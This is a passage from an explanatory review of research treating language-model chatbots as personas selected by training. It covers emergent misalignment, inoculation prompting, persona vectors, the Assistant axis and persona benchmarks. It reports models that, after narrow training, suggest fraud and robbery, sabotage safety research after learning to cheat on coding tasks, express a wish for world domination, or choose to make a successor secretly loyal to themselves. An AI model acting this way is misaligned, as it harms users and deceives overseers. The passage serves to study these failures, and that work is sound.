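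The conditioning view is harder to defend when evidence moves the probabilities in the wrong direction, or fails to move them where ordinary text would continue differently. The base models that ignored a sentence about the coin are the clearest case. Their behavior could be explained by a strong prior for heads or a heavy discount on that kind of sentence, but if we may choose a new prior and discount after seeing each result, Bayes' rule can fit almost anything. A fair test would estimate both from one set of prompts and use them to predict the outputs for another. Zhang, Yang and Wang take a first step by reporting that each model family had a characteristic discount across their two tasks. Both tasks included a sudden change, however, so they don't show whether the same discount would hold for data without one.

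## 2025–2026: training examples as evidence about a character

Post-training changes a model's weights, but we can still treat the training examples as evidence, like the examples in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues had already counted some kinds of further training as conditioning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) used the idea to explain how chatbots get their character. They wrote it for Anthropic's research blog and credited the main ideas to earlier writers, including Andreas, Janus and Shanahan.

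A *persona* is a character that a model can write as. According to the theory, a model learns many personas in pre-training, including real people, fictional heroes and science-fiction robots. Post-training then refines one of them, *the Assistant*, which answers the user in a chat. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request, even on subjects unrelated to the example.

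### Updating on a character

Let c stand for one possible version of the Assistant. A training example with request x and answer y changes its probability by Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Xie and colleagues applied this rule to the hidden source of a prompt. Here, that source is a character. Suppose a user asks for ordinary code and the answer contains a security hole. The table shows what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from one, two and three such examples.

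| Version of the Assistant (invented numbers) | Chance of adding a security hole unasked | Before training | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Careless programmer | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Saboteur | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

If the saboteur also gives malicious answers to half of all other questions, and the other two never do, the chance of a malicious answer to a question about cooking rises from 0.05% to 37%, even though none of the examples mentioned cooking. The increase comes from assuming that the same character answers every request. The formula for reward training with a KL penalty doesn't predict this increase, because it reweights the possible answers to each request separately.

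Marks and colleagues add that the Assistant remains a distribution over characters after training, so the prompt can still shift it. For example, a prompt full of dialogues in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests is strong evidence that it agrees to everything, and such prompts do get models to comply. Post-training can also teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a software tool, which Marks and colleagues treat as new facts about what the Assistant can do. They leave open how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant's character explains.

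### Insecure code and bad car advice

The theory's main case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers on a set of 44 test questions after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal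 or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect doesn't seem to come only from undoing the model's safety training, though the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it as narrow training that "erodes" alignment. Wang and colleagues also gave the new training to a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Before the new training, it had scored 7% on the same test because of a few narrow problems, so a lack of safety training doesn't by itself produce general malice.

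Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. In this kind of training, the model receives only scores for its own answers and doesn't see anyone else's. The model became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

Researchers examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates a model's activity into many features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training text and searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the harmful training. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was active mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other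 features with strong effects were active on sarcasm.

These features are good evidence that the harmful training drew on characters the model had already learned. They also fit a small difference between the models. Those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. In existing text, advice never to see a doctor may well be a joke, but a plausible mistake with technical detail is less likely to be one.

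### How far the update resembles Bayes' rule

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples. With code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the answers were insecure but not when 25% were. The invented numbers above give the same pattern. Each group of four examples favors the careless programmer over the saboteur by about 114 to 1 if one answer is insecure, and favors the saboteur by about 4 to 1 if three are. With health advice, however, misalignment appeared even when only 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. The theory could explain this if people who give wrong medical advice a quarter of the time are more often malicious than people who write insecure code that often, but nobody has measured this.

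The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After the 6,000 insecure examples, about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of training steps. Bayesian updating that weighted every example equally would have produced little change, since 98% of the code examples were still insecure. Training evidently gives recent examples much more weight, just as the models in the coin experiments gave more weight to recent flips. The quick recovery still fits the idea that training selects among characters, because it suggests that the original Assistant was still available.

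### Birds, Terminators and a pangolin

Marks and colleagues also describe cases in which the training examples contain nothing harmful. One model learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if the current year were in the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. A writer who uses those bird names is much more likely than most to be from that period, which could explain the model's answers in a way that a loss of safety training can't.

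In another case, researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator from the second film. If told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. Training had made the Terminator a likely character, and the date in the prompt determined which version of him appeared.

Training text can be evidence about a character even if it only describes the character. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. These descriptions had the same effect as instruction-tuning examples that show how to respond, as they should if both are evidence about a character.

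### Asking for the bad behavior

If training examples are evidence about a character, changing the request should change what the same answer implies. An honest expert and a saboteur will both write insecure code if the user asks for it, perhaps for a security class. If each does so 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the example provides no evidence about which of them is answering.

Betley and colleagues found that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the requests gave an educational reason for it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports a similar result. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully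 in a school play.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They add a sentence calling for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then remove it when people use the model. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would ordinarily pick up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model later often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

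Tan and colleagues tried adding four different texts to the insecure-code training examples. Calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, and so did a longer text saying that its code often contains subtle errors. A very similar text that didn't mention errors failed, as did a string of meaningless symbols. The added text therefore has to describe the behavior. The "evil assistant" line also reduced the misalignment caused by a harmless dataset of unusual tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

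Tan and colleagues explain the method through the training penalty (the negative log-probability of the correct token). To simplify, suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after a prompt that says it always speaks Spanish. The second prompt lowers the penalty from 4.6 to 0.1, which leaves little for training to reduce by changing how the model responds in general. This explanation doesn't depend on the idea that the model plays characters, and it applies to the capital letters as easily as to the evil assistant. The persona selection model mainly adds a reason why insecure code and malice go together.

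### Behavior that comes back

Inoculation can hide a trait instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with inoculation still wrote insecure code, and that several system prompts brought back the broad misalignment. One of these prompts was "You write insecure code", which contains no malicious instruction and was not used in training. They call this result mysterious.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: inoculation, mixing in harmless examples, and training on good behavior afterwards. After any of them, a model could look safe on ordinary questions but still be misaligned when the context resembled the harmful training data. We would expect this if training had taught the model that the Assistant is malicious in one kind of setting and helpful in others.

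Other triggers are harder to explain this way. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that even a prompt with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt can bring the behavior back, although an instruction to be good is poor evidence for an evil character. Comparing the model's internal activity just before it answered with its activity after the inoculation prompt predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts of the prompts. Instructions to be good and to be evil are both about an assistant's morals, so a model may represent them similarly. The trained behavior may depend more on that similarity than on what either instruction implies about the speaker.

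### Directions for traits

If the theory is right, prompts and training should change a character through the same internal mechanism. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues looked for this in 2025. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared its internal activity. The difference is a direction called a *persona vector*. They found vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and making things up. Adding a vector strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. Although the vectors came from prompts, they also predicted how narrow training would change the model's personality.

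Developers can also add such a vector to the model's activity during training and leave it out afterwards. This resembles inoculation, but with a vector instead of a written prompt. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines whether this method makes models easier to trick into harmful answers.

When researchers extracted persona vectors from a model playing various characters, however, they found that it represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently for each one. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, which reports this result, warns that vectors taken from the ordinary Assistant may work less well as a model moves away from that character. Those are the cases in which a developer would most want to detect a bad trait.

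### The Assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the Assistant's position among other characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) answer 240 questions in 275 roles. They averaged each model's internal activity for every role and compared the averages. The roles varied most along a direction that was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, near the default Assistant, while bards, ghosts and tricksters tended to be at the other.

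The researchers then defined the *Assistant axis* as the Assistant's average activity minus the average over all other roles. Pushing a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI. For example, when prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but when pushed, it said it was born in São Paulo.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the activity of two base models, the models' completions of sentences such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. The Assistant apparently began as a helpful human professional and became an AI later. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found something similar for emotions, which simple classifiers could detect as accurately in the activity of base models as in that of chat models.

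Post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous one. So a reply's position depends mostly on what the user just said. This counts against Nardo's claim that a chatbot that has turned bad can't turn back, at least for movement along this axis.

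Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts harm. Across many roles, a model's position after one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. But an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the model's position on the axis. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the minimum:

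h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the position h·v is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2v, which moves the position up to 5. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. With the best settings, the formula reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose those settings using results from the same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

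### Stories about AI in the training text

If the Assistant is an AI, descriptions of AI in the pre-training text are evidence about its character. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in discussions of AI risk, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal.

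Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text by training four 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, they added artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI behaved either well or badly in a high-stakes situation. These made up about 1% of the text. They then told each model it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

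| Pre-training text | Bad action chosen, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad action chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had a large effect, even on scenarios they didn't cover, while those about bad behavior had only a small one. Perhaps ordinary text already contains so many bad AIs that a few more add little evidence.

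All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pre-training still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one, with or without the system prompt. Simple Bayesian updating predicts the reverse, because the model with the worse prior should still do worse after seeing the same new evidence. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has learned it well.

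Marks and colleagues cite the study by Tice and colleagues as showing that descriptions of bad AI make the final assistant worse. In the study's main experiment, these descriptions made the model worse only before post-training, though other ways of adding the documents had a lasting effect. Adding documents describing good AI only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, which also suggests that later evidence counts for more.

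### Is a chat model still predicting text?

In the strictest version of the theory, post-training only conditions the model. A chat model would then still be a predictor of plausible text, conditioned on a lot of evidence about one character, and it should behave like a base model outside a chat.

Even after extensive post-training, a model sometimes treats a request as part of a document, much as GPT-3 did. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a polite request for a poem about cats without the markers that normally surround a user's message. The model continued it as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code with text, in which the request was one of the fields.

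A second experiment gave a different result. A user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means a probability problem about dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to complete the user's sentence. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

A coin flip doesn't depend on which task an AI prefers, so a good predictor should give both sides about the same probability. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks that Sonnet 4.5 likes and dislikes, switching which side of the coin led to which task. The model consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each side close to 50%, so the bias came from post-training.

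Chat training also affects text with no conversation in it. When a document began as instructions for making a biological weapon, Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject, whereas a pure predictor would sometimes continue them.

Most of a network's features keep the same meaning after post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% were new. Many of the new features in such studies concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers of the chat format. The percentage doesn't show how much the new features matter, because a single one that triggers refusals could affect a large share of a chatbot's answers. Researchers may also recognize features learned from human text more easily, which would make the share of new features look smaller than it is.

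### Engine, author, router or agent

Marks and colleagues set out several views of what, besides the Assistant, might be steering the text. They don't think the evidence so far shows which view is right.

On one view, the model is a neutral simulation engine, like a computer's operating system, and only the characters have goals. The coin result would then mean that the Assistant's preferences also influence other characters, including the user who reports the flip. On another view, the model is like an author who arranges events to suit the Assistant. Such an author could also write a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, even though the character never planned to.

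A variation on the coin test, in which the result comes from an automatic log instead of the user, could help separate these two views. If the bias came only from a character who shares the Assistant's preferences, it should disappear, because a log has no preferences. If it remains, and also affects dice or the weather in stories, the authorship view becomes more likely.

A third possibility is that post-training creates a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character answers. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user about what information the system has, but neither character would be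 lying. Researchers could build both versions and check whether a detector that recognizes lying characters from the model's internal activity misses the switch.

On the most worrying view, the model is an agent with its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. People often draw this agent as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the coin result shows that the agent has adopted the Assistant's preferences. A preference that the Assistant doesn't share, and that the model pursues across unrelated kinds of text, would be clear evidence for the view. The notebook file counts against a strong form of it, since the model showed no sign of pursuing any goal outside the chat format. The file is weaker evidence against an agent that acts only when it has something to gain.

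The answer could also change, because Anthropic expects post-training to keep growing and warns that the resulting systems may be less like characters from human text. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an impression, not a measurement.

### Personas as fictional characters

Philosophical work, including *Where is the Mind?*, examines what a persona is. The 2026 paper *Fictionalism about Personas* compares three answers. Realists hold that the model really has the persona's beliefs and desires. Simulationists hold that the model simulates someone who has them. Fictionalists hold that the persona is a character in a text the model generates, so "the Assistant wants to help" is true in the same way as "Hamlet wants revenge."

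The paper defends fictionalism about the Assistant. It argues that realists can't explain how training would produce beliefs and desires, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions. Fictionalism explains why people can predict a chatbot's behavior from its apparent beliefs and desires, as readers do with characters in novels, without assuming that anything in the network has them.

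All three views are meant to explain the same behavior, so the experiments above can't easily decide between them. The paper still recommends that researchers distinguish properties of the model from properties of its characters. In the coin experiment, a preference for dice problems can belong to the Assistant, but the skewed probability of heads belongs to the model, because no character in the text controls the coin.

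### Could the theory have failed?

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that training can select for traits such as "helpful" and "harmless" fairly easily. But it argues that the theory doesn't fully explain how AI behaves now or will behave in the future, and that relying on it to make superhuman AI safe is probably risky. The paperclip example gives some support to this worry, because if a few examples can produce a whole character with good traits that nobody trained, they can also produce bad traits.

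Another worry is that the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. If insecure code had not made models malicious, someone could have said that the theory predicts this, because most insecure code comes from honest programmers who don't know better. But under the update rule, the examples should make saboteurs more likely than before, even if they are rare, provided that they add security holes more often than other people do. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change, but we would need measured priors and likelihoods to predict whether the change will be large enough to notice.

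Unhuman mistakes give the theory another way to avoid failure. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was true. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a coherent character and did it badly. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, put this distinction into a formula:

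P(output | task, prompt) = ∫ P(persona | task, prompt) × P(output | task, persona) d(persona)

This is the same mixture formula, with a continuous range of personas as the hidden sources. A model can go wrong by selecting an unsuitable persona or by simulating a suitable one badly. Unless researchers can measure selection and simulation separately, they can attribute any strange output to either one.

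Predictions made in advance would be more convincing. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures how strongly unsafe answers and sycophancy appear in the domain a model was trained on, and uses this to predict how strongly they appear in another domain. The researchers fitted the relationship on some models and tested it on one they had left out. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, and about 11 when they left out a whole family of models. The predictions were poor for some models and pairs of domains, even where the relationship looked strong across all the models together.

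These results show that the spread of a trait is fairly regular, but the predictions came from other trained models and did not use information about the kinds of people in the training text. A stricter test would start with a base model and estimate from its continuations how often someone who gives bad car advice also recommends fraud. Researchers could then use that estimate to predict how often the model will recommend fraud after training on the car advice, and record the prediction before training it.

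## 2025–2026: how far an assigned character or setting changes behaviour

On the conditioning view, describing a character in a prompt should change what the model writes, because different people write and do different things. A good test of this checks whether the output fits the description and how the output changes when the description is removed. Checking the fit alone isn't enough, because a model told to play a cautious accountant might have acted just as cautiously without the description.

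### Shopping in character

In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for wireless headphones on behalf of an invented consumer. In half of the 720 conversations, the prompt gave the model one of six maximum budgets between $50 and $500 and told it to keep the budget secret. In the other half, the prompt described the consumer without naming a price, for example as a consultant who flies often and wants a reliable premium product. The descriptions were meant to suggest the same six price levels. Another model then read each conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

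The estimate rose by $100 for every extra $100 in the intended price when the buyer had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. The estimate still rose by $93 after the researchers deleted mentions of the buyer's job and possessions from the conversations, so those details weren't what gave the price away. The description had affected how the buyer shopped, including which features it asked about and which price differences it expressed concern about. Reynolds and McDonell had expected this kind of effect when they advised users to name a character instead of listing what they wanted.

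However, the two kinds of prompt differed in more than one way, since the secret budgets came with a confidentiality instruction and no description. The buyer and the estimator were also both language models, so they may share the same stereotypes about what a consultant pays, regardless of what real consultants pay.

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,460 everyday tasks. Each prompt describes a person with hundreds of attributes, and the task depends on one or a few of them without naming them. For example, a vegan has to order dinner from a menu that includes meat. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in line with all the relevant attributes in 84.7% of the tasks, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did so in 50.5%.

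The researchers also presented each errand, with the same persona, as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of the 140 errands in each format, but only 64% in all four. If its failures in the four formats had been independent, it would have passed about 52% in all four, so the persona carried over between formats to some extent. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna passed 38% in all four. Smaller models did especially badly in chats, where the other speaker kept suggesting choices that didn't suit the persona. Even strong models sometimes acted out of character. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both installed photo-sharing apps when setting up a new device as a persona who distrusted social media.

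These scores measure how often a choice fits the persona. Huang and colleagues made sure a model couldn't pass by always picking the first option, but their main results include no runs without the persona, so the model might have made some of the right choices without it.

### Stories restarted halfway

In *ANIMASK* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues did remove the persona. They took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts and stopped each one 50% to 70% of the way through. From the text up to that point, a language model wrote a persona for each main character, with traits, values, speech habits, relationships, secrets, memories and goals. Another model then played all the main characters from there. They ran 240 of these replays across six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They had first checked that none of the models could recognize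 the stories or continue them from memory.

A separate model kept track of the world, played the minor characters and determined the outcome of each action, but nothing steered the plot. A replay ended when the central conflict or all the goals were settled, when two rounds in a row brought no real change, or when it reached a limit on rounds or time.

Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. A standstill ended 118, 102 were still going at the limit, and 13 ended in some other way, such as a failed goal. In one original script, a secretary accepts a deal that would save her cousin, but in all six replays she neither accepted nor refused it.

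Zhang and colleagues contrast the 7 replays with the original stories, 39 out of 40 of which resolve their central conflict, but the two figures come from different measures. The 39 are stories that a judge model scored 6 or 7 out of 7 for how close the conflict was to being settled. On that measure, 44 replays (18%) qualify, which is still far below the proportion of originals.

One explanation is that the models themselves are cautious. Another is that nobody in the simulation was planning towards an ending, as a novelist does. The instructions may also have encouraged quiet stories. They allowed waiting and hesitation when these suited the character, and included the line "Never add drama for its own sake." On the conditioning view, these words make a story in which little happens a more likely continuation. The researchers didn't try other instructions, so we can't tell how much the wording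 mattered.

### What the persona calls for and what the model will do

To separate the persona's influence from the model's, Zhang and colleagues write the probability of an action as a product:

P(action | persona, story so far) ∝ q(action) × w(action)

q is how strongly the persona calls for the action in that situation, and w is how readily the model writes the action regardless of the character. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with w as the prior and q as the likelihood.

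Suppose a model with no persona would negotiate 70% of the time, refuse openly 25% of the time, and use force or deceit 5% of the time. A ruthless persona gives these actions strengths of 1, 2 and 8. Multiplying each probability by its strength gives 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, and dividing each of these by their sum, 1.60, gives the probabilities in the third column. The last column uses strengths of 1, 5 and 100.

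| Action (invented numbers) | No persona | Ruthless persona | Extremely ruthless persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Refuse openly | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Use force or deceit | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The ruthless character still negotiates more often than anything else, because the model started with a strong preference for negotiating. A more extreme description can overcome this preference, but no persona can produce an action whose w is zero. The model might still describe such an action if someone interviewed the character, because describing force and using it are separate actions, each with its own w.

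The researchers couldn't measure q and w directly, so they compared three labels at each of 3,846 decisions. A judge model placed every action on a five-step scale:

- **Yield**: give way or drop a plan.
- **Hold**: wait, watch or avoid acting.
- **Press**: pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
- **Oppose**: openly refuse, accuse or challenge someone.
- **Cross**: use force, threats, theft or deception, or break a rule.

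The judge read the persona and the situation, but not the character's action, and named the step the persona called for, plus a neighboring one if the persona clearly supported it. It also labelled the action from the replay. Finally, the researchers replaced the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the model act again. They kept the character's name, location, memories of events and the story so far.

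### A decision in Lady Varne's house

In one story, the restorers Caspar Wick and Nell Sorrel have finished a job in Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to be paid and leave. In round 13 of the GPT-5.5 replay, Isolde orders her servant to keep the front door shut, send Caspar to the foyer and take Nell to another room.

According to his persona, Caspar puts loyalty to a companion in danger above his own comfort, so the judge decided that he should oppose the order. In the replay he opposed it by moving closer to Nell, refusing to be separated from her and proposing that they both go to the foyer. Without the persona, he walked to the foyer as directed and looked for ways out, which the judge labelled as "pressing". This counts as a decision that the persona changed.

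In the replay with Claude Sonnet 5, Isolde's persona placed her own supremacy above any moral limit, and she said so in every interview the researchers held with her during the story. But at a point where the persona called for force, she backed off and made a more cautious choice. The model without the persona also backed off.

Isolde's case was not unusual. In interviews, characters averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowing their own traits, relationships and secrets, and their scores didn't fall as the story went on. But a character's score for traits had almost no correlation with how often the persona changed that character's actions.

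### How much the persona changed

The main results cover the 2,824 decisions by characters whose interviews showed that the persona was still present. The action suited the persona in 80% to 86% of these decisions, depending on the model. Without the persona, the action would have suited it anyway in about three decisions out of four. The persona led to a different, suitable action in 16% to 18% of decisions for five of the models, but only 7% for Gemini.

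The figure of "fewer than one choice in five" is a minimum, because the researchers removed the persona from a single decision but kept the story so far, which the model had written with the persona in place. If Caspar has been stubborn for twelve rounds, a model that conditions on that story should keep him stubborn even without the description. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the true share lies between the share of actions the persona visibly changed and the share that suited the persona. For GPT-5.5, these bounds are 17% and 86%.

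They also replayed all 40 stories with GPT-5.5 and no personas from the start. At first the model inferred much of each character from the names, memories and earlier scenes, but it drifted from the original persona as the story went on. None of these replays ended with a goal achieved, and 27 ended in a standstill, compared with 24 when GPT-5.5 had the personas.

The model's default was more cautious than the persona called for in about one decision in six, and less cautious in about one in ten. The next table breaks the results down by what the persona called for.

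| Persona calls for | Action matches, without persona | Action matches, with persona | Action is weaker, with persona | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 59% | 67% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Hold | 66% | 69% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Press | 80% | 86% | 3% | 52.9% |
| Oppose | 70% | 85% | 8% | 18.3% |
| Cross | 66% | 80% | 20% | 17.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go, but the table only partly supports this. Characters crossed a line in 80% of the decisions where the persona called for it, so w was clearly not zero. Crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any miss is necessarily a weaker action. Characters who should have given way, at the bottom of the scale, pushed harder a third of the time. The models seem to pull characters towards the middle of the scale, where most decisions lie, as a strong prior would. The persona made the most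 difference when it called for opposing someone or crossing a line, raising the share of matching actions by about 15 percentage points.

The labels are uncertain. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 decisions by hand and agreed only moderately. The judge agreed with their majority at least as well as they agreed with one another. On part of that sample, which had more disagreements than usual, the researchers attributed 18% of the actions to the persona and the judge attributed 25%.

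All six models were post-trained, so removing the persona showed the habits of a chat model, not a base model. Under the persona selection model, these would be the Assistant's habits persisting when the model plays other characters. The same experiment on base models would show whether the caution comes from post-training or from the stories in the training text.

### One persona, several models

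If a persona fully determined the text, different models given the same persona should produce similar text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, October 2026) tested this on a simulated social network, using 43 personas from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents. Each persona had a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. Five open models took turns playing the personas and wrote about 145,000 posts and comments over 214 simulations.

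The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in these texts. It identified the model in 92% of cases and the persona in 32.6%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for five models and 2.3% for 43 personas, so both clearly affected the text. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because picking one of 43 is much harder than picking one of five. It is more informative to average all the texts for each combination of model and persona. When the researchers did this, the most similar other combination had the same model 92% of the time. The models also had verbal habits that persisted under every persona. GLM-4 repeatedly wrote that things "resonate deeply", and gpt-oss-20b repeatedly mentioned audit trails.

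These habits affected how other agents responded. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small played it than when gpt-oss-20b did. In networks with two models, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. In networks with four models, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%. Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that the choice of model matters more as networks become more mixed. But every four-model network included both gpt-oss-20b, which attracted the most comments, and Magistral-Small, which attracted the fewest. Only some of the smaller networks included both, which could account for part of the increase in the variation explained by the model.

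### Small changes to a description

Researchers can also measure the effect of each detail in a persona. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (September 2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how far this shifted a model's probabilities between two answers. They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each pair consisting of a base model and a post-trained version of it.

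A persona detail's effect in the base model was a good guide to its effect after post-training. Multiplying all the base model's effects by a single number, chosen for each pair of models, predicted the effects after the first measured stage of post-training fairly well. This removed between 64% and 79% of the squared error from assuming that personas had no effect. Post-training therefore seems to have kept much of what the base models had learned about how different people answer, while making the effects stronger or weaker. The changes weren't uniform, though. In OLMo-3, training on example responses strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task.

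The exact pattern of changes didn't carry over to other models. In 40 of 42 cases, taking the pattern from one pair of models and adjusting its overall strength predicted the effects in another pair less accurately than using the same multiplier for every attribute. Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem. In all six pairs tested, measuring the pattern again under the new wording gave better predictions than reusing the old one.

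This is some evidence against the idea that a model infers a person from the description and then answers as that person, because two descriptions of the same person should have nearly the same effect. But the new wording also changed the perspective from which the model answered, so it wasn't a pure paraphrase. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern was still useful in four of the six pairs.

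A strong response to personas does not guarantee realistic answers. In a separate comparison with human surveys, the more responsive model in each pair sometimes matched people's answers less closely. Adjusting the temperature largely fixed this, but the models still put some groups in the wrong order.

### Do expert personas improve accuracy?

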